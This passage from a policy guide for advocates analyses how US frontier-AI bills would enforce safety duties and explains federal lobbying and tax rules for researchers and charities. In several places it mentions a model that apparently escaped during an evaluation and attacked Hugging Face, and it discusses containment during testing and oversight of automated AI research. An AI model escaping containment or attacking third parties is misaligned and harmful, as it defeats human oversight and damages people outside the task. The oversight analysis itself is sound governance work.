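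Congress could avoid much of the problem by attaching disclosure to something a company accepts voluntarily, as the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act does with testing agreements. A developer that had agreed to answer questions would find it harder to argue that its answers were compelled. This works only if the agreement is valuable enough to keep companies from walking away, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to walk away.

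Advocates can also ask the committee to build a record of why it wants the information and why a narrower rule would not be enough, because courts look at both. Testimony on how officials would have used a report about the Hugging Face attack would help more than general statements about danger. Advocates should also ask for a severability clause, which is meant to keep the remaining duties in place if a court strikes one down. With that clause, confidential incident reporting would have a better chance of surviving if a judge decided that published risk assessments went too far.

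## Choosing how the duties are checked and enforced

A company that has to publish a safety framework can still lie in it, ignore it or never write it. The provisions in bills before Congress range from fining a company for a false statement to keeping a model off the market until the government approves it. A group that asks for "accountability" should expect an aide to ask which of these it wants and who would check and enforce it.

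### Fines and false statements

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who had opted in could sue a developer that knowingly misstates something in a transparency report. The developer would not be liable if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Otherwise, a court could impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continued would count as a new one.

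Companies object that the threat of fines leads lawyers to strip reports down to what the law requires. That is a real drawback, but the good-faith exception protects honest mistakes, and the lawyers can't cut the items the bill requires. The bigger weakness is that the ban covers only transparency reports. Lying in an incident report to the Commerce Department would already be a crime under the general federal statute on false statements to the government, but lying in a framework that a company only posts on its website might not be. The government could still sue the company for failing to comply with its framework, but it would have to prove what the company did.

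The same maximum fine applies to most other breaches of the July bill, such as publishing no framework or reporting an incident late. The fine for one violation lasting thirty days would be at most $30 million. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The fine would be about 0.18 percent of that, or roughly four hours' revenue. The same fine could ruin a small company. A developer can qualify as "large" with little more than $50 million in revenue over three years, and $30 million would be about 60 percent of that.

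The total also depends on how a court counts violations. The bill is unclear on whether a company that ignores five commitments in its framework for a month has committed one violation or five, so the maximum fine could be $30 million or $150 million. The European Union's AI Act avoids part of this problem by letting regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for a company taking in $17 billion a quarter. An advocate who thinks the federal fine is too small for the biggest companies could ask for a percentage of revenue as an alternative maximum.

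The June discussion draft had the $1 million daily figure. IAPP's *A view from DC*, from an association of privacy professionals, contrasts it with the state laws, whose caps don't rise with each day of a violation. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan confirms that the July bill kept the figure. An advocate would need to check the full text of the November revision or the MONITOR Act before attributing the figure to either. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promised civil penalties in their November announcement, but the release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs gives no amount. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill makes $1 million a day the minimum, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a summary on a bill-tracking site, so the penalty for a 30-day violation would be at least $30 million.

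### Whistleblowers

A company's own workers are the people most likely to know that it has broken its framework. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties, and Obernolte and Lieu introduced a House version. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI or a security vulnerability that could let someone steal the technology. It would also cover reports that a company has failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. This last protection matters most because a company can do something very dangerous with AI without breaking any law.

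The worker could go to a supervisor, a federal regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. If the company retaliated, the worker would file a complaint with the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won could get the job back, double back pay and damages. The company could not use an employment contract to take these rights away. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports.

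The bill protects workers who report to their employer or the government, if they reasonably believe that there is a violation or danger. It does not protect someone who sends model weights to a newspaper or a competitor. These limits address the usual objection that an employee with a grudge could leak trade secrets.

The July bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower section. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that this section was one of several provisions taken from existing bipartisan bills. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting a violation. That is slightly too strong, since anyone could use the bill's confidential channel to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's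 weights. But an employee could not use it to report that the company had skipped a test it had promised to run, and the bill would not stop the company from firing an employee for reporting anything. Restoring the protection is one of the easier things to ask for, because it requires no new agency and Obernolte has already sponsored it as a separate bill.

### Private auditors

The July bill would make every large developer hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had kept the commitments in its framework. If a developer had committed to test each model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the auditor would look for the test records, question the staff who ran the tests and report any model released without being tested. The auditor would not need a government license, but would have to show competence and use people with expertise in frontier model safety.

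A company can pass this compliance audit by following a weak framework. Very large developers would therefore also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. The organization would report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say how it would respond to any recommendations, and the organization would then have seven days to give its opinion of the response.

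The developer would choose and pay the auditor in both cases. Neither the developer nor a compliance auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other services. It approved accounts that turned out to be false. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee auditors and banning them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

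The July bill partly addresses the risk of lenient audits by licensed organizations. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke an organization's license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organization had identified the flaw and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. A lenient auditor would therefore risk its whole business to keep one client. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would also report every year on whether the auditors were still independent. *Congress moves at tech pace* links this provision to the lessons of finance. The compliance auditors need no license, so they would face no similar threat. An advocate could ask for the Under Secretary to assign auditors to companies, or for a limit on how many years a company can keep the same auditor.

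The standard the licensed organizations would apply needs as much attention as their independence. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a company expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits, and an auditor estimates a 10 percent chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model would seem to pass. Any workable safety standard has to allow for benefits, but this one lets customers' gains justify a risk to people who get nothing from the model. The bill could prevent this by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe that applies whatever the benefits, but someone would have to estimate that probability, which no one can yet do reliably.

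#### What happens to the findings

An independent verification organization would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. Within 30 days, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask for the full report and supporting material. If an official thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary would decide whether the bill allowed it, but the bill doesn't specify what happens if the redaction isn't allowed.

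A compliance auditor would send its report to the company, which would publish a redacted version. The bill is inconsistent about which version the Under Secretary would receive. One passage gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy on request, but another requires a company to send the Under Secretary the complete text of anything it redacts. Congressional staff could fix this with one sentence.

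Neither auditor could block a release. If a licensed organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order a halt. For less urgent problems, the organization could recommend corrections, but the bill doesn't clearly require the company to make them. It requires the company to describe the action it "has taken or intends to take", and leaves mandatory corrections to later regulations. A company might comply by describing very little. An advocate could ask for a deadline by which the company must either make each correction or persuade the Under Secretary that it is unnecessary.

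The bill's list of violations that carry a fine has a smaller mistake. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which a company can hardly violate, but omits the next subsection, which requires companies to keep their assessment records for five years. A company that destroyed those records early might therefore not owe a fine under the bill.

#### The argument over private assessment

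*The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, in Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that private bodies can adapt as models change, while technical standards in a statute can't. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress shouldn't just pay CAISI to run the tests. Adequate tests don't exist yet, it points out, and the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, that depend on whatever access companies give them. A legal duty to hire auditors would bring money and people into the field.

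The lack of good tests is also the best argument against relying on auditors' conclusions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for a federal framework, warns that third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods nobody has developed. This objection is much weaker against compliance audits than against certificates of adequate safety, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the test it promised even if the test is poor. A group that wants results soon could focus on compliance audits.

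Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that promotes AI auditing, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies went further in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, posted on the website of ARI (2026). It called for mandatory, independent audits and for binding safety standards set by government, not companies. A group could support both positions, with Commerce setting the standards and private auditors checking compliance.

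### Government evaluators

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the evaluators would test models before the company used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government standards. The company would not choose or pay the evaluators, so they would have no contract to lose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and federal bank examiners already work full-time inside the largest banks.

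Testing before internal use would cover models that a company never plans to sell, but it might still come too late. The model that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an evaluation, so government evaluators could cause a similar accident. A testing requirement should come with rules on how securely to contain the model during the test.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would instead give the testing to the Department of Energy, which would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has secure facilities, supercomputers and staff with clearances. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not deploy its model. But the bill only requires developers to take part, so a company could apparently cooperate fully, do badly on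 the tests and still release its model.

The department would also have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan could recommend licensing or a new agency, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favorable analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The bill also leaves nationalization open as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence, which gives opponents an easy argument against what is otherwise mainly a testing bill.

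Companies worry that every official with access to a model's weights is another person who could leak them. This risk is real, and a government collection of several companies' weights would be a very attractive target for spies. Keeping the weights on the company's own machines and bringing evaluators there, as the SAFE AI Act seems designed to do, reduces the risk. But evaluators who spend years in the same office may come to see problems as the company does, so it would help to rotate them between companies.

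### Orders to fix or stop a model

A test result changes little if nobody can act on it. The ordinary remedy in the July FRONTIER Act is a court order. If a company skipped a test it had promised in its framework, the Attorney General could ask a judge to make the company run it. This process is slow but gives the company a full hearing.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI impose requirements directly. According to the passages Hashim and colleagues quote, CAISI could make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing its models. It could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Opponents can fairly object that growth in capabilities is hard to measure, since a model may gain on one test and lose on another. Limits on inputs are easier to enforce because a company knows,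 for instance, how much computing power it gives to automated research, and an evaluator inside the company can check.

The July FRONTIER Act would allow direct intervention only in emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after preliminarily determining that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The Secretary could also issue a partial order, such as a ban on one use of the model until the company added a safeguard.

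The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days unless the Secretary issued a final order. The final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with new findings. The company could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

This gives one political appointee a lot of power. A Secretary could stop a company's main product for weeks before any court considered whether the evidence justified it, because the bill allows only constitutional challenges to a provisional order. The bill does limit this power by requiring a written explanation and notice to Congress within three days, putting the burden of proof on the Secretary at the hearing, and forbidding a second provisional order based on the same facts. An advocate worried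 about misuse could ask Congress to require that a judge review the order within a few days, since courts regularly handle emergency requests that quickly.

The fine for ignoring an emergency order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, which may be less than the cost of obeying. Anthropic took in an average of about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so suspending a model that accounted for a tenth of its sales would cost about $18.5 million a day. The criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison for willfully violating an order is therefore the stronger threat.

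The halt power is more limited than it may appear. It applies only to risks that meet the bill's definition of catastrophic, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have justified an order by itself. It would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the section takes away some existing powers while granting a new one. A halt also can't recall a model whose weights the public has already downloaded, and for those models only a check before release is of much use.

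### Licensing before release

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require that check. As Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it, and independent verification organizations would do the evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce block an unacceptably dangerous model, so a developer could go ahead with a release if the government did nothing.

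Opponents say that a license would slow useful products and favor companies that can afford lawyers, and that an administration could use it to punish its critics. These objections are serious, but the United States already has something like licensing, without set rules to govern it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. On July 8, 2026, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

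If officials approve releases in practice, a statute could at least set criteria and a deadline and let the company appeal. This would address concerns about favoritism better than concerns about delay, because a licensing process usually takes longer than an informal request, which can be resolved by phone. A deadline would help with delay if the bill stated whether a late decision meant approval or refusal.

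The bill under negotiation in the Senate would create a duty of care and let the government block certain models, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reported that the extent of this power was still under discussion and that the dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts. The other two negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, so by September senior Republicans were seriously considering some power to block models. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's own draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would arguably make it harder than it is now to block a dangerous model.

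### Liability for harm

Liability applies after the harm is done, but it can cost a company far more than any fine in these bills. A person or business that is harmed can sue the developer, which pays for the damage if it loses. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Hugging Face is the obvious example of such a third party. Under ordinary negligence law, it would generally have to prove that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when nobody has agreed on what reasonable care means for a frontier model. It would not have to prove this under a rule that made OpenAI pay for what its model did, however careful the company had been. An advocate would need to check whether the SAFE AI Act's wording goes that far.

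The Senate draft would create a duty of care, which is closer to negligence. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A court would presumably compare what a company did with what a responsible developer would have done, so published frameworks and audit reports would become evidence. The reported terms leave open whether victims could sue or only the government could, which may determine whether the duty has any value to someone who has been harmed.

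The main weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a model caused $500 billion in damage, its developer would go bankrupt and most victims would get little. The developer also has less reason to guard against the very worst outcomes, since it would lose everything in a $100 billion disaster and no more in a larger one. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if the damage exceeds that coverage, all operators contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide more than $15 billion. A similar rule for AI would give insurers a reason to inspect developers, but the insurance would be hard to price because insurers have almost no past losses to work from.

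The July FRONTIER Act creates no right for victims to sue developers, and it shields licensed verification organizations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. The exception is a suit over death or serious physical injury from willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, so an auditor that was merely careless would pay its victims nothing. A limit on damages is easier to justify than near-total immunity, even if, as supporters can argue, nobody would enter the business without some protection because no auditor could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster.

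### The proposals compared

The table covers the five bills and the Senate draft as they stood on December 5, 2026.

| Proposal | Evaluator | Enforcing agency | Power to block | Penalty | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private auditors that the developer chooses and pays; licensed ones for very large developers | Commerce; US and state attorneys general bring suits | Emergency orders only | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | Emergency power at enactment; frameworks and compliance audits after a year; licensed assessments later |
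| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Independent verification organizations | New regulator in Commerce | Yes, for dangerous models | Amount unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce, including CAISI | Yes, by the Secretary of Commerce | Civil penalties, amount unconfirmed | Emergency halts almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | New regulator in Commerce | Yes, release needs approval | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
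| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part | At least $1 million per day | Program within 90 days |
| Senate draft with a duty of care | In dispute | Not settled | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Not settled | Not settled |

Hashim and colleagues consider the November revision of the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three newest proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards. A member who finds the SAFE AI Act too intrusive may still support the revision.

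### Whether the agency could do the work

Most of these bills depend on the Commerce Department having people who understand frontier models. CAISI is the obvious place to put them. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. No statute guarantees its existence, so a future Commerce Secretary could close it.

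The June discussion draft would have established CAISI in law and authorized $100 million a year for it for fiscal years 2027 through 2029. An authorization only permits spending, so the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. The annual amount equals what Anthropic took in every 13 hours during the third quarter. It would pay for 250 technical employees, assuming each costs $400,000 a year including benefits and office costs, and leave nothing for computing.

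The July FRONTIER Act dropped all of this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical commentary, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI and gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary, with none of the draft's funding. The bill also omits the draft's special hiring authority, which would have let the office pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. That scale's maximum is just under $200,000, far below what a leading AI company pays an experienced researcher. The commentary also cites the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano from CAISI as signs that the agency is in trouble.

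H.R. 9363, a House Science Committee bill, could supply part of what is missing. Its June text would have Commerce establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment, changing CAISI's full name but keeping its initials (House Science Committee, 2026). An advocate who supports the FRONTIER Act could ask members of the committee, which also has jurisdiction over part of that act, to combine the two bills. The advocate should also ask the appropriations committees for money, because an authorizing bill can't provide it.

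Private auditors reduce the number of civil servants the government needs, but someone still has to license the auditors, read their reports and recognize a bad one. The auditors also need time to organize. If the July bill became law on July 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules. If the first organization got its license on the day of that deadline, very large developers would have one year, until late December 2028, to hire an auditor, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029. The year begins only when the Under Secretary licenses an organization with room for a client, so if none qualified, it would never begin. The White House has separately told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, which may help the auditing business start earlier.

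Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. On the same assumption, most of its duties would begin in January 2029, roughly when the July FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to have hired their licensed assessors. An agency needs time to recruit evaluators and write standards, and companies can reasonably ask to see the standards before they have to meet them. But some duties need little preparation. Congress could ban false statements and retaliation against whistleblowers from the day the president signs the bill, and could require incident reports as soon as Commerce has a secure way to receive them. Advocates who can't get the delay shortened could ask for those provisions to start first.

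## Lobbying rules for researchers and nonprofits

When a researcher asks a House aide to restore whistleblower protections to the FRONTIER Act, her legal duties depend on two sets of rules that define lobbying differently. The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) requires people who regularly lobby for pay, or their employers, to register and report, but doesn't limit how much they lobby. Tax law limits how much a charity can lobby, and it counts some communications that the LDA leaves out.

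### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

Under the U.S. Code, a lobbying contact is an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation, regulations, programs or nominations. An organization whose own staff lobby for it is its own client. Covered officials include every member of Congress and everyone who works for a member, a committee or the leadership. An email to a junior aide therefore counts, and one to a researcher on a congressional fellowship most likely does too. The definition also includes "legislative proposals", so it covers the SAFE AI Act draft even though it has no bill number. A citizen who writes to her senator on her own behalf has no client, so she isn't making a lobbying contact.

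A person is a lobbyist under the Lobbying Disclosure Act only if someone pays her, she makes more than one lobbying contact, and she spends at least 20 percent of her time for a client on lobbying over a three-month period. Research and planning count as lobbying if she does them for use in lobbying contacts, so a half-hour meeting that took ten hours to prepare counts as ten and a half hours.

An organization with a lobbyist on staff must register if its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 in a quarter, or if it expects them to. An outside lobbying firm must register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*, these amounts took effect in January 2025 and will next change on January 1, 2029. An organization has 45 days to register after it hires someone to lobby or after a lobbyist on its staff makes a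 second contact, whichever comes first.

Suppose two researchers at the same institute each meet House aides four times in a quarter. One spends 15 percent of her time on lobbying and the other 25 percent. Each costs the institute $150,000 a year, or $37,500 a quarter.

The first researcher isn't a lobbyist, so if she were the only person who talked to Congress, the institute wouldn't have to register, however much it spent. The second is a lobbyist, but her lobbying time costs only $9,375, so the institute wouldn't have to register for her work alone. However, the $16,000 test covers all the institute's lobbying, including the first researcher's $5,625. Their lobbying costs $15,000 in total, and a $1,500 trip to Washington would bring that to $16,500. The institute would then have to register and report expenses of $20,000, because the form rounds to the nearest $10,000. It would list only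 the second researcher as a lobbyist.

The act exempts many communications from its definition of a lobbying contact. These include testimony to a committee, statements for a hearing's public record, published articles, simple requests for a meeting and written comments in a public rulemaking. A written answer to an official's request for specific information is also exempt, even if an aide made the request by phone. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) warns that exempt communications still count toward the 20 percent if they support other contacts that are lobbying. A researcher who testifies and then visits six offices to press the same points should probably count the time she spent on the testimony.

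#### What registrants report

A registered organization files a report within 20 days after each quarter, so the report for the last quarter of 2026 is due on January 20, 2027. Each report lists the organization's lobbying expenses, the issues and bills it lobbied on, the chambers and agencies it contacted, and its active lobbyists. The first time an organization lists a lobbyist, it must disclose any covered government job that person held in the previous 20 years. The reports are public, so anyone can also look up what AI companies spend on lobbying.

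An entry in a lobbying report must include enough detail for readers to see what the group wanted, such as "H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act, deadline for reporting critical safety incidents" rather than just "H.R. 9925". A coalition that registers must also name any member organization that contributes more than $5,000 to its lobbying in a quarter and helps plan that lobbying. It can leave out a member already listed on its website, unless that member largely controls the lobbying.

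The organization and each of its lobbyists also report certain political contributions twice a year. Anyone who knowingly breaks the act can face a civil fine of up to $200,000, and anyone who does so corruptly can go to prison for up to five years.

### How much a charity may lobby

Charities may lobby as long as lobbying isn't a "substantial part" of what they do. This limit comes from section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers most research institutes and universities. The section also forbids them to support or oppose candidates for office.

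Nobody has defined "substantial" precisely. The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including money spent and time given by staff and volunteers. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Under the Insubstantial Part Test* (2021) cites a federal court decision from the 1950s that used a threshold of 5 percent of an organization's time and effort, but the IRS hasn't adopted that figure. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption. It may then owe a tax of 5 percent of its lobbying spending, and managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe the same.

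Most public charities can replace this vague test with a spending limit by making the 501(h) election, which they do by filing the short Form 5768. Churches and private foundations can't make this election. It applies to the whole tax year in which a charity files the form, so a charity on a calendar year can still cover 2026 by filing before December 31.

The limit depends on the charity's exempt purpose expenditures, which are roughly its total spending minus some fundraising and investment costs. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the scale. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the calculation is:

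| Part of the budget | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2 million | | $250,000 |

The charity may spend up to a quarter of its $250,000 limit, or $62,500, on grassroots lobbying, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Charity Excise Taxes* (2020). This spending counts toward the $250,000. A charity that does no grassroots lobbying can spend the full amount on direct lobbying.

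The penalty for a small overrun is mild. If the charity spent $300,000 on lobbying, all of it direct, it would owe a 25 percent tax on the extra $50,000, or $12,500. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying averaged more than 150 percent of the limit over four years, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025). For this charity, that means an average of more than $375,000 a year.

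For most small and medium-sized groups, the election is the better choice because it sets a dollar limit they can plan around and doesn't count unpaid volunteers' time. It suits the largest charities less well because the limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A university with a $1 billion annual budget could therefore spend only 0.1 percent of it on lobbying.

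### Direct and grassroots lobbying

For a charity that has made the election, a message to a legislator or legislative staff is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a position on it. Specific legislation includes proposals not yet introduced. A briefing on how AI models escape from test environments is not lobbying if it takes no position on a bill or proposal. Adding "so Congress should pass the FRONTIER Act" could make it lobbying.

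Grassroots lobbying addresses the public and has a third element, a call to action. The regulation (eCFR, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*) defines a call to action broadly. Asking readers to call their senators, printing a legislator's phone number, and naming the members of the committee that will consider the bill all count. A newsletter that only praises the bill usually doesn't. A stricter rule applies to paid advertisements in the mass media during the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill.

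If a charity asks its own members to write to Congress about a bill that directly concerns them, the cost counts as direct lobbying, which has a larger spending allowance than grassroots lobbying. If it asks them to urge the general public to write, the cost counts as grassroots lobbying.

### Research and technical advice

Researchers benefit most from the exception for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. The work can reach a firm conclusion, even that Congress should pass a particular bill, if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. A charity can send the work to congressional offices, but it can't limit distribution to people on one side of the issue or directly ask readers to contact Congress.

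A charity can lose this protection if it later uses the work to lobby. Suppose it spends $70,000 on a report that endorses the SAFE AI Act, sends it to 50 people, and two months later emails it to 10,000, asking them to write to their senators. The IRS could treat the whole $70,000 as grassroots lobbying, which would put the charity in the earlier example over its $62,500 limit. The charity could avoid this by first distributing the report widely without a call to action. The rule also applies only to costs from the six months before the lobbying use.

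Technical advice is exempt when a committee or other governmental body asks for it in writing. An email from a single aide isn't enough. Before replying, a charity that wants to use the exception should ask for a letter written on behalf of the committee, and it should make its answer available to all the committee's members.

Some activities that are exempt under the LDA are not exempt under tax law, though groups often assume they are. The table shows where the two laws differ for a charity that has made the 501(h) election.

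| Communication | Lobbying contact under the LDA? | Lobbying under tax law? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking an aide to have the member cosponsor a bill | Yes | Yes, direct |
| Testimony on a bill at the charity's own initiative | No | Yes, direct |
| Testimony after a committee's written request for technical advice | No | No |
| Written answer to one aide's question, supporting a bill | No | Yes, direct, unless it is nonpartisan analysis |
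| Email asking the public to call Congress about a bill | No | Yes, grassroots |
| Public comment on a proposed agency rule | No | No |

The last row will matter if Congress passes a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which leaves much of the detail to the Commerce Department. A charity could then propose exact wording for the department's rules without using any of its lobbying allowance.

### Advocacy arms and foundation grants

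Many groups outgrow these limits and set up a second organization under section 501(c)(4), which covers social welfare groups. The second organization pays no tax on most of its income and can spend its whole budget on lobbying for its cause. It can also do some election work, as long as that isn't its main activity. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has an Action Fund of this type.

The main drawback of a 501(c)(4) is that donors can't deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, and most foundations prefer to fund charities. A 501(c)(4) that lobbies also can't receive federal grants or loans. A group with both kinds of income therefore usually keeps its research in the charity and moves most of its lobbying to the 501(c)(4). The two need separate accounts, and the 501(c)(4) must pay its share of any common staff and office space so that the charity doesn't subsidize lobbying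 beyond its own limit.

A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one family or company, has no lobbying allowance. If it spends money on lobbying, it owes a tax under section 4945, as the Code of Federal Regulations explains. It can still fund charities that lobby, either through a general grant that isn't earmarked for lobbying or by supporting a specific project up to the cost of its non-lobbying work. If $40,000 of a $200,000 project is for lobbying, the foundation can normally give up to $160,000, and the charity has to find the rest elsewhere, for example from individual donors. The charity should read the grant agreement before spending a general grant on lobbying, because some foundations forbid this even when the law doesn't.

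### Universities and federal grants

The LDA's exemption for public officials does not cover colleges and universities, so a professor who lobbies for a state university can be a lobbyist under the act. If the university has registered, it must include the cost of her lobbying in its reports even if she spends only 2 percent of her time on it.

Universities usually have a government relations office and may require staff to tell it before they contact Congress on the university's behalf. A professor who speaks only for herself should say so, use her own time and email account, and mention her title only as identification. Policies differ, so she should check her university's before arranging a meeting.

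Federal cost rules generally bar universities and nonprofits from charging lobbying costs, including salary and travel, to a federal grant. For example, a researcher whose entire salary comes from a National Science Foundation grant can't charge the grant for an afternoon spent asking senators to support a bill. The grant doesn't prevent her from lobbying with other money, but she needs time records that show which money paid for which hours. She can charge the grant for some factual presentations on the funded research when Congress makes a documented request.

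### Gifts to members and staff

Members and staff can generally accept a gift worth less than $50, as long as gifts from the same source total less than $100 a year. This allowance doesn't cover gifts from registered lobbyists or from organizations that employ or retain them. An unregistered institute could buy an aide a $20 lunch, but generally couldn't once it registered. Coffee at a briefing and copies of a report are normally fine, and the rules allow free attendance at some large events. Sponsored trips need advance approval from the House or Senate ethics committee.

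Each registered organization and lobbyist must certify twice a year that they know the gift and travel rules and haven't knowingly given a gift that breaks them. The House votes on its rules at the start of each Congress, so groups should recheck the limits in January 2027.

### Money from abroad

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. The principal can be a government, a political party, a company or a foundation. Foreign money alone doesn't make a group an agent. If a British foundation gives an American institute $300,000 for AI policy research and leaves the conclusions and strategy to the institute, FARA probably doesn't apply. It probably does if the foundation tells the institute which senators to visit and what to ask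 for.

An agent of a foreign company or private foundation can usually avoid FARA by registering under the LDA instead. An agent too small to need LDA registration can register voluntarily, according to U.S. House of Representatives guidance. Someone who lobbies for a foreign government or political party can't use this route, even if the money comes through a private intermediary. An institute that takes money from a foreign government's AI agency should get legal advice before it talks to Congress about anything the agency wants.

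Even when FARA doesn't apply, a registered organization may have to name a foreign funder in its LDA filings. This applies if the funder finances, directs or controls a substantial part of the organization's activities, even if it gives little or nothing for lobbying. If the funder contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying, the organization must also state the amount when it registers. A lobbyist must answer truthfully if an aide asks during a meeting whether the client is foreign.

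## Approaching congressional offices, testifying and commenting on drafts

Once a group has chosen its requests and settled its lobbying status, it usually finds the committees that will handle the bill, chooses offices, asks for meetings, holds them, follows up and offers wording. Several AI advocates have described this work in detail. They all had reasons to present it as a success, so their counts of meetings are more useful than their opinions of how well the meetings went.

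### Finding the committees

Congress.gov lists the committees for any bill that has a number, but an advocate working on a draft has to predict them. The Speaker refers House bills to committees, normally on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who compares the text with each committee's jurisdiction. No committee has exclusive jurisdiction over AI, so a bill's wording can change which committees receive it.

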